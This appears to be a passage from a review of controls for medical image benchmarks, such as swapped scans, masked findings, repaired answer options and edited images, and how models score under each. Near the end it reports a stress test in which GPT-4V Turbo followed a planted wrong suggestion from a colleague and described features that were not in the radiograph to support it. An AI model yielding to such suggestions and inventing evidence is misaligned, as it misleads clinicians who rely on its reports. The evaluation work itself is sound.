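Replacement scans are chosen only by the finding in the question, so the new patient may differ in age, other diseases, and the tubes and wires visible on the radiograph. A positive swap score therefore shows that a model responds to something in the image that tends to accompany the diagnosis, but not necessarily to the finding itself. For example, a model that detected only chest drains would change many of its pneumothorax answers in the right direction.

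The direction of the X-ray beam is another possible clue, because technicians often take portable radiographs of very ill patients from the front and other radiographs from behind. Lotfinia and colleagues checked this on the 680 questions whose two replacements had the same beam direction as the original. The four image-using systems scored 16.1 to 33.5 on these questions, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. All the categories stayed the same. Some of the original score may have come from beam direction, although the 680 questions may also differ from the rest in other ways. Future tests could also match replacements on visible devices.

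The averages hide large differences between findings. Under the opposite-label swap, the four systems changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, three of the four changed no more than 5.7%. These three gave nearly the same answer for every patient, although they count as systems that use the image.

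Swapping scans is easy with these questions because they have no case history. On a benchmark with histories, the replacement scan can contradict the text. If the prompt describes a tall, thin man of 22 and the replacement shows the chest of an elderly woman with a pacemaker, a careful model might flag the mismatch instead of interpreting the scan. The replacement therefore needs to match the history in everything except the finding. Even then, the history would suggest a pneumothorax while the scan showed none, so a model that kept its diagnosis might have read the scan correctly but given more weight to the history.

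### Blacking out the finding

Masking keeps the patient the same, so it avoids many of these differences. It also tests the narrower claim that a correct answer depends on the place where a radiologist saw the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box in the 452 questions that had one and counted how many of each system's correct answers changed. Since the finding is present in every case, each change was from yes to no.

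A black rectangle could change an answer merely because it looks strange, so the comparison is a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the same radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues tried placing it in the image corner farthest from the box and, as a "matched mask", usually at the mirror image of the box on the opposite side of the chest.

| System | Finding masked | Corner masked | Matched position masked |
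|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The figures are shares of correct answers that changed. In every row, hiding the finding changed the largest share, and the differences from both comparison masks are statistically significant. Still, each system kept at least 66% of its correct answers when the marked region was hidden.

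The table omits Mistral-Small-4-119B because it answered yes to only 25 of the 452 questions, too few to measure anything. LLaVA-Med-7B's answers didn't change under any mask.

### Why the matched position shrinks the effect

Subtracting the corner result from the result for the finding gives MedGemma-1.5-4B an effect of 27.9 points. Using the matched mask instead of the corner reduces the effect to 18.2 points. Gemma-4-26B's effect falls from 27.0 to 19.8 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B's falls by about half, from 7.7 to 4.0.

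A rectangle in the corner often covers a shoulder, the abdomen or empty background and leaves the lungs intact, so it is a poor test of how hiding part of the chest affects a model's answers. A matched mask usually hides anatomy similar to what is hidden when the finding is masked, so it better measures the general effect of masking. Masking the finding changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers and the matched mask changed 13.5%, so most of the changes seen with the finding hidden may have little to do with the finding.

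The matched mask can also overcorrect. Pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs, often affects both sides, so a mirrored rectangle may hide more of the same disease. On edema questions, the corner mask changed between 12% and 27% of the three vision-language models' correct answers, while the matched mask changed between 33% and 58%. Subtracting the matched mask's rate may therefore remove part of the response to missing evidence along with the side effects of masking. The effect of hiding the finding is probably between the two estimates, closer to the corner-mask estimate for diseases of both lungs and closer to the matched-mask estimate for disease in a single spot.

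The results by mask position support the same conclusion. Mirrored masks changed between 11% and 19% of the three models' correct answers. Lotfinia and colleagues shifted the mask along the same side when a mirrored one would have overlapped the box, and these shifted masks changed only 3% to 6%. But the two groups contain different mixes of findings, because overlap occurs mainly with boxes near the middle of the chest, such as those around the heart.

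### Evidence outside the box

The RAD-DINO classifier had the highest swap score of the eight systems and, among those that use the image, the smallest response to masking (6.3%). Since it receives no text, it must find enough evidence elsewhere in the image, in other signs of the disease or in devices that accompany it. A low masking result is therefore weak evidence of a text shortcut. In the same study, two of the three radiologists read 100 radiographs with the finding masked, and both kept most of their correct answers.

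Some boxes also leave part of the finding visible. In 176 of the 452 cases, radiologists had marked the finding with several boxes, but the mask covered only one. Counting only the 276 cases with a single box raises the share of changed answers from 29.8% to 37.6% for Gemma-4-26B but lowers it from 17.5% to 13.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the finding's main location. They accepted almost none of the edema boxes. Masking every box would help when a finding has several, but not when the boxes are in the wrong place.

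Masking an enlarged heart doesn't fully hide the finding, because a black rectangle drawn to fit the heart still shows how wide it is. The radiologists accepted every box for this finding, yet masking it changed only 3.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers and 1.0% of the classifier's, compared with 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's. Qwen3-VL-32B and the classifier may have been using the outline of the mask. Covering healthy patients' hearts with rectangles sized for enlarged hearts would test this, since a system that relied on the outline would start to diagnose enlarged hearts in those patients.

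Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 82% to the correct answers that changed when the finding was hidden and 94% to those that did not. The other image-using systems showed the same pattern. Answers close to the threshold are easier to overturn, so masking changes these as well as answers that depend on the hidden area. Recording the change in probability for every question would avoid this dependence on the threshold.

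Black rectangles are unlike anything in an ordinary radiograph, and swapped scans differ from the original in many ways at once. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by editing a radiograph to remove only the finding. The edit would have to be undetectable to the model.

### When classifiers worked without the lungs

If a model still does well after the researcher has masked all the relevant evidence, it must be using something else. In spring 2020, many groups reported accuracies above 90% for networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs. Most of them took their COVID-19 images from a single public repository and their other images from older collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could tell these sources apart when the lungs were masked.

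They resized the images so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square of up to 300 by 300 pixels. This left a frame of shoulders, neck, image borders and labels. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to identify which of four collections each image came from. With the largest square, the AUC for telling any two collections apart was between 0.928 and 0.999. A network trained on the usual mixture of collections could therefore have scored well at detecting COVID-19 by recognizing which collection an image came from.

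Maguolo and Nanni then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, again with the lungs hidden, but kept one of the other collections out of training and used it for the test. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The results ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, so most of the apparent skill disappeared. The lowest AUCs came from a collection of children's radiographs, which the network tended to misclassify as COVID-19 because they did not resemble the other collections used in training.

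Maguolo and Nanni trained new networks on the masked images, so their result shows how much information the edges contained. It does not show that a network trained on complete radiographs relied on the edges. Training a text-only model on a benchmark has the same limitation. Lotfinia and colleagues instead masked the images only during testing, which measures what an existing model depends on but gives it images unlike those it was trained on.

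### A picture that supports a wrong option

The Microsoft researchers who withheld images from journal questions also ran a multiple-choice version of the opposite-label swap. They took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each picture with one showing a disease from the incorrect options. The question text and options stayed the same, but a different option became correct. They found the new pictures with Google Image Search, looking for the same type of image and body part, and reviewed each one by hand.

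| Model | Original picture | Picture supporting another option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The Microsoft researchers take the drops in score as a sign that the models had learned to associate particular pictures with particular answers and could not interpret new ones. The scores after the swap do not fit the strongest form of this explanation. A model that had memorized the answers and ignored the pictures would have scored zero, and random guessing would have scored 20%. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it must have used the new pictures.

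Accuracy could also fall for other reasons. The wording supports the same answer as the original picture, but a different answer from the new one. Models can often guess the original answer to NEJM questions without any picture, and after the swap those guesses are wrong. The new pictures may also be harder to interpret, because NEJM editors choose images that show a disease clearly, whereas a picture from a web search may show a milder or less typical case. Some diseases among the options may also be hard to recognize from any single picture.

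The wrong answers help to separate these explanations. Models relying on memory or the question's wording should give the original answer, whereas models misled by a difficult picture should name whichever disease it resembles. Two of the published examples, each testing five models on three replacement pictures, contain 15 wrong answers in total. Only five of these were the original diagnosis, and four of the five came from one picture meant to show porphyria. In the other example, all five models diagnosed Paget disease, a bone disorder, from a picture meant to show a cerebral aneurysm. None gave the original answer, Chiari malformation, a displacement of brain tissue into the spinal canal. Their agreement on the same new answer suggests that the picture was ambiguous or badly chosen. Two examples can't settle this for 40 questions, but the same count over all the wrong answers could.

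A further control would be to have doctors answer the altered questions, which would show whether the new pictures are harder for people too. Another would be a same-label swap, replacing the NEJM picture of dermatomyositis with a picture of the same disease from the web search, so that the wording and the new picture agree. If GPT-5 still scored about 83%, neither memory of the original pictures nor the general quality of the search results could explain its lower score on the altered questions.

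### Similar images with different answers

A substitute can also be a near match for the original. Zafar and colleagues represented each image as a list of numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. For each question, they looked among the images with a different recorded answer for the one whose list was most similar to the original's. They used 500 questions from each of ten benchmarks to test Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its smaller 3B version and two versions with further training.

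The scoring uses the original answer, so a model that reads the new image should lose accuracy. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general benchmarks, which include questions about charts and everyday photographs. Zafar and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that medical answers depend much less on the image.

The selection rule weakens this conclusion because it compares the recorded answers for two images, and those answers may belong to different questions. Suppose the original question is "Is this a CT scan?" and the answer is yes. The most similar image is another CT scan, recorded with the question "Is the liver normal?" and the answer no. The pair qualifies because the answers differ, but the correct answer to the original question is still yes for the replacement image. In the pools that Zafar and colleagues built this way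 for training, the average similarity was 0.967 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and some pairs reached 1.00. Medical benchmarks often ask several questions about one image, so some replacements may have been copies of the original.

This problem affects general benchmarks less. Two bar charts can look alike and still contain different numbers, so the answer to a question about a value will usually change. A model that performs better with the original images also has more accuracy to lose. The difference between 6.5 points and 48 to 61 points may therefore reflect both weaker use of medical images and replacements that often left the correct answer unchanged. Having a doctor answer each original question from the replacement image would separate these two effects.

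Zafar and colleagues also used similar images to train CORAL, their modified version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. During training, the model earned one point for a correct answer and an extra half point if its answer changed when the similar image replaced the original. Any change earned the half point, even from one wrong answer to another. When both images had the same correct answer, a model that got the original right could earn the half point only by getting the similar image wrong.

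On the 400 medical questions, CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). Three of the four benchmarks also supplied images for the training pools, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with their style. The largest gain, 15 points, was on one of these three, PMC-VQA. On VQA-RAD, the only benchmark that did not supply training images, the gain was 6 points (interval −6 to 18).

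The effect on image use is less clear. The Visual Hallucination Rate, which counts questions answered correctly only with the shuffled image, fell from 14% to 6%. But although CORAL was trained to change its answers, it kept the same answer on 69.8% of the questions when the image was shuffled, compared with 51.8% for the original model. A model that changes its answers less often has fewer chances to go from wrong to right. Calculating from these figures, the share of answers that shuffling turned from correct to wrong also fell, from about 27% to 22.5%. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the less frequent answer changes as an unfavorable result. Their comparison of medical and general benchmarks does not include CORAL, so it can't show whether the model learned to distinguish the similar images.

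### Pairs chosen because models confuse them

A cleaner design is to choose two images first, then write a single question that has a different answer for each. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) contains 176 such pairs from a public collection of radiology images. Each pair had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 according to BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and at most 0.75 according to DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. These thresholds are meant to select pairs with a plainly visible difference that the medical image encoder has lost.

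GPT-4 then used the captions of each pair to write a question with two options, and a radiologist corrected the questions and rejected poor ones. Because each question is asked about both images and the correct answer differs between them, a model that relies only on the text can't score above 50%. Sepehri and colleagues also report set accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly for both images. Random guessing gives 25%, and a model that always gives the same answer for both images gets 0%.

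| Model | Both images correct | Individual questions correct | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 61.9% | 67.1% |
| o1 | 21.6% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.5% | 50.9% | 84.1% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1.1% | 49.7% | 95.9%–100% |

The abstract states that all available models perform below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was above 25%. For the others, "below random guessing" makes the results sound worse than they are. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 132 of the 176 pairs. In the other 44, it was right about both images 33 times and wrong about both 11 times. Its set accuracy was low because it rarely distinguished the images, though it was usually right when it did.

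The swap score allows a fairer comparison. Each question has one image for each answer, so doubling the individual accuracy and subtracting 100 gives a measure of the same form as the swap score. GPT-4o scores 12.5 points on this measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 23.9, close to Qwen3-VL-32B's 22.7 on ordinary chest radiographs. But these pairs are harder by design, and scores on them don't predict how often a model would confuse two randomly chosen scans.

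*DoubleTake* (2026) raised set accuracy by having models reason about both images of a pair together. GPT-4o improved from 18.75% to 27.84%, and the best result was 43.75%, for a model that *DoubleTake* lists as Gemini 2.0 Pro. *DoubleTake* gives that model's set accuracy without the method as 29.55%, but Sepehri and colleagues reported the same figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the two other accuracy and confusion figures also match. Part of the 14-point gain could therefore come from comparing two different models.

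A model that sees both images can also raise its set accuracy without reading either one better. If it gave the two images different answers and guessed which answer belonged to which image, it would get half of the pairs right. With the new method, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 49% of pairs instead of 75%, but its accuracy on individual questions fell slightly, from 56.25% to 55.11%.

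## Removing giveaway features from records, answer options and images

A researcher can remove one feature that may give the answer away, leave the evidence in place, and run the model on the original and edited versions. This is the reverse of masking a finding, which removes the evidence and keeps everything else. A model that answers from the evidence should score about the same on both versions. If the score falls without the feature, the feature was probably helping.

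This inference can fail if the edit makes the question harder for some other reason, because even a model using the evidence will then do worse. It can also fail if the question contains two cues to the same answer, because a model that loses one can use the other and score the same.

### Variables left out of patient records

Vu and Balloccu removed giveaway features before they ran any model on their depression and cognitive-decline cohorts. Both cohorts contain many variables, and some nearly reveal the diagnosis. The paper gives suicidal thoughts as an example. Postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral candidates in clinical psychology or related fields helped choose which features to exclude. All had research experience with the patient groups.

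Drawing up such a list requires deciding whether each variable is evidence for the diagnosis or practically the diagnosis itself. Suicidal thoughts are hard to classify. They are one of nine symptoms in the standard American criteria for major depression, and any psychiatrist would ask about them, so a benchmark of psychiatric diagnosis that left them out would withhold legitimate evidence. Vu and Balloccu, however, wanted to know whether mentioning an MRI scan changes a model's answers. Excluding suicidal thoughts makes sense for that purpose, because the mention can have little effect if the record already makes the diagnosis obvious.

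The opposite mistake is to leave in proxies, variables that carry the same information under another name. The depression records still include 25 statements about resilience, among them "I like myself" and statements about having enough energy and staying interested in many things. A life-events questionnaire covers major changes in sleeping and eating habits. Low self-worth, fatigue, loss of interest, disturbed sleep and changed appetite are all on the same list of nine symptoms. This overlap may be why the largest model could classify 87% of the people correctly from the record alone.

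The wording of the task can also give away the answer, though less obviously. The records show whether a person currently has a specific phobia, an eating disorder or an alcohol use disorder, and the prompt's alternative to depression is "Control (no disorder detected)". A yes in any of these fields contradicts that label, so a model could infer depression by elimination. In the second cohort, the records still include each person's level of independence and type of residence, which could hint at the diagnosis because losing the ability to live independently helps distinguish dementia from milder decline.

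Other proxies help only a model trained on the cohort. For example, the depression variables include the date of the interview. If a study recruited most of its patients in one year and most of its healthy controls in another, the date would predict the diagnosis, but a model would have to learn this from labeled examples because general medical knowledge doesn't link the two.

Vu and Balloccu don't report results with the excluded variables put back, so the exclusion is a precaution and not yet a control. Running both versions would show how much each model's results depend on those variables. It would also help to train a simple classifier to predict the deleted variable from the remaining ones. If answers about stress and resilience predict suicidal thoughts well, deleting the variable for suicidal thoughts has removed little information.

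### Finding cues in six sets of questions

Wang and colleagues ran both versions. They started with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six sets: MedXpertQA, the JAMA and NEJM quizzes, the medical part of the academic benchmark MMMU, image questions from the study platform AMBOSS, and MedThinkVQA, whose cases include several images. They used fixed rules and AI models to search these for suspicious features, such as a correct option longer than the rest, a wrong option containing "never", or a phrase shared by the question and the correct option.

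A flag showed only that a question might contain a giveaway. The correct option was longer than every other option in 21.6% of the questions, close to the 22.1% expected by chance. The higher figure of 35.3% apparently also counts questions where the correct option tied for longest, and length can't help a model choose between tied options. The imbalance is concentrated in MedThinkVQA, where the correct option was the single longest in 38.5% of the questions, compared with 20% expected by chance, and in the JAMA quiz, where the figures were 32.1% and 25%.

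GPT-5.4 then repaired some of the flagged questions with the smallest edits it could find. For length cues, it could rewrite one or two wrong options but not the question or the correct option. At least one rewritten option had to be five or more characters longer than the correct one. The model was instructed not to add new diagnoses, anatomical details or empty filler such as "as clinically appropriate", and to give up if no safe edit existed. Of 375 attempts, 306 passed the checks.

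The other two kinds of repair yielded 101 pairs each. The first softened or replaced words such as "only", "all" and "never" in wrong options. The second dealt with correct options that stood out because only they contained a phrase about a place, direction, source or range. GPT-5.4 usually fixed these by giving wrong options a similar form, for example by turning "chest radiograph" into "radiograph of the chest", but it could also reword the correct option.

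Medical experts reviewed a sample of 150 repairs, 50 of each kind, so most of the repaired questions had only automated checks. The experts judged 142 repairs medically valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They also judged that 91 repairs clearly reduced the cue, 57 reduced it partly and two did not reduce it, which means at least part of the cue remained in over a third of the sample.

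### One option set before and after repair

The invented pneumothorax question from the beginning can serve as an example. Its correct option has 64 characters and its longest wrong option has 18. A repair under these rules might look like this:

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| B | pericarditis | pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) |
| C | rib fracture | rib fracture |
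| D | pulmonary embolism | pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in one of the arteries of the lung) |
| E (correct) | right-sided pneumothorax with partial collapse of the upper lobe | right-sided pneumothorax with partial collapse of the upper lobe |

Option D now has 75 characters, so choosing the longest option gives a wrong answer. The additions only define terms and don't change whether either diagnosis is correct. "Pulmonary embolism in a branch of the right pulmonary artery" would sound more natural to a doctor, but it adds a side and a location, which the rules forbid.

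The repair is still incomplete. Option E is the only one that names a side and a lobe, so a model that favors specific answers could still pick it out. Options B and D now have brackets, which is a new difference in form. Shortening option E to "pneumothorax" would be cleaner, but Wang and colleagues kept the correct option fixed in their length repairs so that both versions would have exactly the same correct answer.

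### How far accuracy fell

Seventeen models answered each original and each repaired question 20 times. The table gives the average change after repair, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the models chose wrong options that GPT-5.4 had edited and wrong options it had left unchanged.

| Cue removed | Pairs | Accuracy | Edited wrong options | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
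| Length | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Spatial wording | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 | −0.69 |
| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |

For spatial wording, the last two columns cover only the 46 pairs in which nothing but wrong options had changed.

Models varied widely around this average. Removing the length cue lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 10.7 points and MedGemma-27B's by 9.3, but GPT-5.4's by only 1.8 (95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 0.8). Removing the spatial cue lowered GPT-5.4's score by just 0.5 points. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the group and may have relied little on these cues. It also wrote the repairs, which could have made them easier for it than for the other models.

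The effect on the whole benchmark is also modest. A fall of 6.58 points on 306 questions means about 20 fewer correct answers, which lowers accuracy across all 7,706 questions by 0.26 points. If repairing all 1,664 questions with a uniquely longest correct option had the same effect, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points, compared with almost 9 when the image was withheld.

### Answering from the options alone

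Showing a model only the answer options tests how much the cues in them help in total. Thirteen open models averaged 29.7% accuracy without the question or image, about 7.6 points above chance. Adding the image, still without the question, raised the average to 43.8%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to guess answers from the options, facts about their form (such as their rank by length) and the name of the source. The training data came from the same six sets and from other medical question collections. The model scored 38.1% on 3,743 questions kept out of training.

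| Question set | Chance | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | 20.0% | 57.8% |
| JAMA | 25.0% | 51.7% |
| NEJM | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| MMMU, medical part | 26.0% | 33.9% |
| AMBOSS | 17.2% | 33.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 20.0% | 26.5% |

The two sets with the clearest length imbalance are also the easiest to guess, but length can't fully explain this. Always choosing the longest option in MedThinkVQA would score about 40%, well short of the trained model's 57.8%. The model must have learned other habits of the question writers, perhaps including which diagnoses tend to be correct. Repairing the length cues would not remove these other patterns.

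These results also led Wang and colleagues to assemble MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions that are harder to answer without the image.

### Whether the edit only made the question harder

An edited question can be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. A rewritten option may be awkward to read or may have become a more convincing wrong answer. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to rule this out.

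The models chose the edited options more often and the others less often. This is evidence against general confusion from awkward wording, which should have spread the additional errors over all the wrong options. It doesn't show whether the edited options attracted more answers because they were longer or because their new wording sounded more plausible.

Wang and colleagues addressed this with a reverse control, in which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shortened the correct option and left the others unchanged. Answering from the options alone, the tested models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often. In 71 of the 306 pairs, the correct option was no longer the single longest, and the models chose the longest wrong option 4.8 points more often. That option had not been rewritten, so more plausible wording can't explain the increase. This is the best evidence that models favor an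 option because of its length.

The main figure from the reverse control is less convincing, because in the other 235 pairs the correct option was still the longest after the edit. If the 71 pairs accounted for the whole average fall, the correct option would have lost about 29 points in them, far more than the longest wrong option gained. The correct option therefore probably also lost answers in many pairs where it was still the longest. Either it matters how much longer the correct option is than the others, or the deleted words had made it attractive for reasons other than length. Some evidence supports the first explanation. On unedited questions whose longest option was wrong, the models chose that option more often the longer it was compared with the others, although a longer wrong option may also be better written.

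As a negative control, Wang and colleagues used 21 questions whose "shortened" version was identical to the original. The share of correct choices changed by −0.27 points (95% confidence interval −1.32 to 0.79). This shows that results were stable across repeated runs, but not that rewriting is harmless, because none of these questions were rewritten. A more informative negative control would edit a wrong option just as heavily but keep it shorter than the correct one. In the pneumothorax example, "pericarditis" could become "inflammation of the pericardium". If accuracy fell as much as after a length repair, length would not be the cause.

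The spatial repairs raise a separate problem, because adding a phrase to a wrong option also makes it longer. In seven of the 46 pairs with changes only to wrong options, the edited option became the single longest. Without these seven, the change in how often the edited options were chosen was still 2.7 points higher than the change for the untouched ones (interval 0.5 to 5.0). The wording itself therefore does seem to have an effect, but it could be very small.

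For absolute wording, it may be impossible to separate the cue from the question's difficulty. "This condition never requires surgery" is easier to reject than "this condition rarely requires surgery", partly because a doctor who knows of one exception can rule out the first statement but not the second. Softening such an option also removes a valid reason for a knowledgeable reader to reject it. A fall of 3.5 points is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut here than it would be for length.

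### Replacing every wrong option

The Microsoft researchers who withheld images from journal questions made much larger changes to the answer options. In one test they reordered the options, which removes any advantage from preferring a particular letter or remembering that the answer was B. Reordering preserves the wording, however, and the models that had named dermatomyositis without seeing the picture still did so.

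In another test, the researchers replaced wrong options with new ones and kept the correct answer. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy on the 175 questions that need the image moved in opposite directions:

| Options | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% | 28.6 points |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% | 70.9 points |

Without the image and with the wrong options replaced, GPT-5 scored exactly at the level of guessing, so its earlier advantage must have depended on the original wrong options. It may have recognized the whole set from its training data, or the correct answer may have stood out against them. A cue in the correct option alone, such as a disease that is popular in picture quizzes, would still have helped after the replacement unless the new options were equally appealing.

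Accuracy with the image rose because the new wrong options were easier to rule out. The editors of a medical quiz choose alternatives that resemble the correct diagnosis, so telling them apart can require a fine detail in the picture. If the alternatives are diseases that look quite different, a rough impression of the picture is enough. GPT-5 was given the same pictures in both versions, and its 90.9% accuracy in the second doesn't show that it read them better.

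Replacing the wrong options thus made the questions both more dependent on the image and easier, so a benchmark can be undemanding even if performance drops sharply when the image is withheld. This also explains why Wang and colleagues aimed for minimal edits. Changing every wrong option removes many cues at once, known and unknown, but it also produces a different test of image reading.

### Drains, ink and other objects in the picture

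Researchers studying medical image classifiers encountered giveaway features before anyone was testing vision-language models. For example, the classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined did much better on pneumothoraces with a chest drain than on those without. That comparison involves different patients, who may also differ in pneumothorax size or how ill they are. A removal control would test the classifier on the same radiograph with and without the drain.

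Skin cancer classifiers have a similar weakness. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before they remove it, and a classifier trained on photographs of marked moles can learn to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma. Cropping can remove ink beside the mole without altering the mole. A drain is harder to remove because it crosses the chest, so editing it out means inventing the lung behind it.

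Wang and colleagues decided against such edits for the same reason. They examined 1,347 possible cases of medical devices or treatment materials that might reveal an answer, and found nine confirmed cases and 48 borderline ones. In one confirmed case, the question asks which of several radiographs best fits a child with a genetic disorder of collagen, a protein that strengthens bone. The correct radiograph shows a long metal rod in the bone. A Qwen3-VL model chose the wrong radiograph when given the question, but the right one when given only the images and option labels, and its explanation mentioned the rod. Wang and colleagues recommend dropping the question in confirmed cases.

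### Arrows and labels edited out of images

Wang and colleagues identified 856 cases in which an arrow, circle or other added mark pointed directly to the finding that the question was about. They tried to remove the mark in 370 of these cases. An AI model located the mark, and an image editor produced five versions of each image, filling in only the pixels under the mark. After automated checks for leftover traces and damage to the medical content, 200 pairs of original and edited images remained. Experts reviewed 46 of these edits and judged 45 valid.

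Removing the marks had little effect on accuracy. The family averages imply a mean fall of about 1.1 points across 16 models. Qwen3.5-35B lost 3.75 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55, while GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B lost 0.05 each. Models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but evidently did not always need them. The MedGemma family mentioned them in about 41% of its answers, yet its average accuracy rose slightly after they were removed.

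Wang and colleagues also counted cases of harmful reliance, in which a model cites the mark and answers correctly with it but incorrectly after its removal. This happened in 5.6% of the GPT-5.4 answers that cited a mark. The model's overall accuracy barely changed, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some answers change between any two runs, so the 5.6% can't be attributed to the arrows without a count of such changes on unedited images.

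Even a clear fall would need careful interpretation, because an arrow shows a model where to look but the model still has to identify what is there. For the young man with chest pain, an arrow at the edge of the collapsed lung would make the line much easier to find, but a model that followed it would still be using the radiograph. The arrow is a shortcut only if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can find the abnormality unaided.

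Text in an image can reveal more. In one MMMU question, the correct answer is a filter in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, and the brand name of such a filter can be read on the radiograph. A MedThinkVQA image includes a table that names the correct diagnosis, and the same model answered that question correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Such cases are rare. Of 4,122 questions with text in their images, Wang and colleagues judged 65 to be at high risk of revealing the answer, and only 15 of these could be fixed by editing the image. They have no accuracy figures for the edited versions.

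One attempted repair shows why so few were suitable. The correct diagnosis was a twisted left fallopian tube, and a label in the image read "Left fallopian tube". Erasing the label also erased its arrows, so any change in score could have come from losing either the name or the location.

### Neutralizing social details

Case histories often mention a patient's ethnicity, occupation, housing or drinking habits. Some of these details are medical evidence, such as work with asbestos in a patient with scarred lungs. Others play no part in the intended reasoning but may lead a model to a diagnosis it associates with a certain group. Wang and colleagues selected 302 questions in which they could delete such a detail or make it more general without changing the correct answer. They excluded questions where the detail was relevant to disease exposure or the standard treatment. Experts agreed with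 all 50 edits they reviewed.

Averaged over 17 models, accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. The six Qwen3.5 models lost 1.3 points on average, and the average changes for the other three families were within 0.3 points of zero. The average change can be near zero even when many individual answers change, because a stereotype can lead a model to the correct diagnosis in some cases and a wrong one in others. Of the 372 answers whose explanations relied on a patient's race, ethnicity or origin, 69 were correct with the detail and wrong without it. Comparing this with the number that became correct after the detail was removed would show whether these details helped the models more often than they misled them.

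## Changing the text while the image stays the same

The reverse of swapping scans is to keep the image and add a true or false claim about the patient's illness to the prompt. Telling the model that a scan is missing or repairing an answer option also changes only the text, but neither adds such a claim.

Suppose the radiograph of the tall, thin man of 22 clearly shows the edge of his collapsed lung. An informative text describes his sudden one-sided chest pain. A neutral text mentions only that he came to the emergency department and had a radiograph. A misleading text describes three days of fever and a productive cough, which suggest pneumonia. The radiograph is enough to make the diagnosis, so a model that reads it should choose pneumothorax all three times.

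Like a same-label swap, the neutral text shows how many answers would have changed anyway. Researchers should also count how many of the changed answers match the diagnosis the misleading text suggests. If the text misled the model, its new errors would concentrate on that diagnosis instead of spreading over all the wrong options, as they would if the model were just unstable.

### More text, better answers

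*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested models that are now several generations old on 945 Image Challenge quiz cases and 69 long case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On the quiz, the best model, GPT-4V Turbo, scored 37% with only the image, 48% with only the text and 63% with both.

They also sorted the quiz questions into ten groups by length, from 4 words to 128. With each step up in length, GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy rose by 10.2% of its previous value, and the other three models' by 8.9% to 11.8%. Compounded over nine steps, a 10.2% rise makes GPT-4V Turbo about 2.4 times as accurate on the longest questions as on the shortest. The people who took the quiz averaged 49% and did no better on longer questions.

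This comparison uses different questions, which may differ in more than length. For example, recent questions tend to be longer, and GPT-4V Turbo scored 54% on questions from before 2018 but 79% on questions from 2018 to April 2023. The rise from 37% to 63% is better evidence because it comes from adding text to the same questions and images. In the long case reports, where the text already contained much information, adding the images either made no difference or worsened the results.

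### A colleague's wrong suggestion

GPT-4V Turbo had answered 348 quiz questions correctly from the image alone. Buckley and colleagues asked these questions again with an added sentence that began "Your esteemed colleague has taken a history of present illness" and said that the symptoms closely fitted a wrong option, trying all four wrong options for each question. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of its responses. When they instead added an invented case history that strongly suggested a wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

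One of the images was a chest radiograph of a 23-year-old man with a pneumothorax after a car accident. The model's answers agreed with all four wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery, the model described a widening in the middle of the chest, which is a classic sign of dissection. It reported irregular vertebrae in the same image when the suggestion was vertebral fractures.

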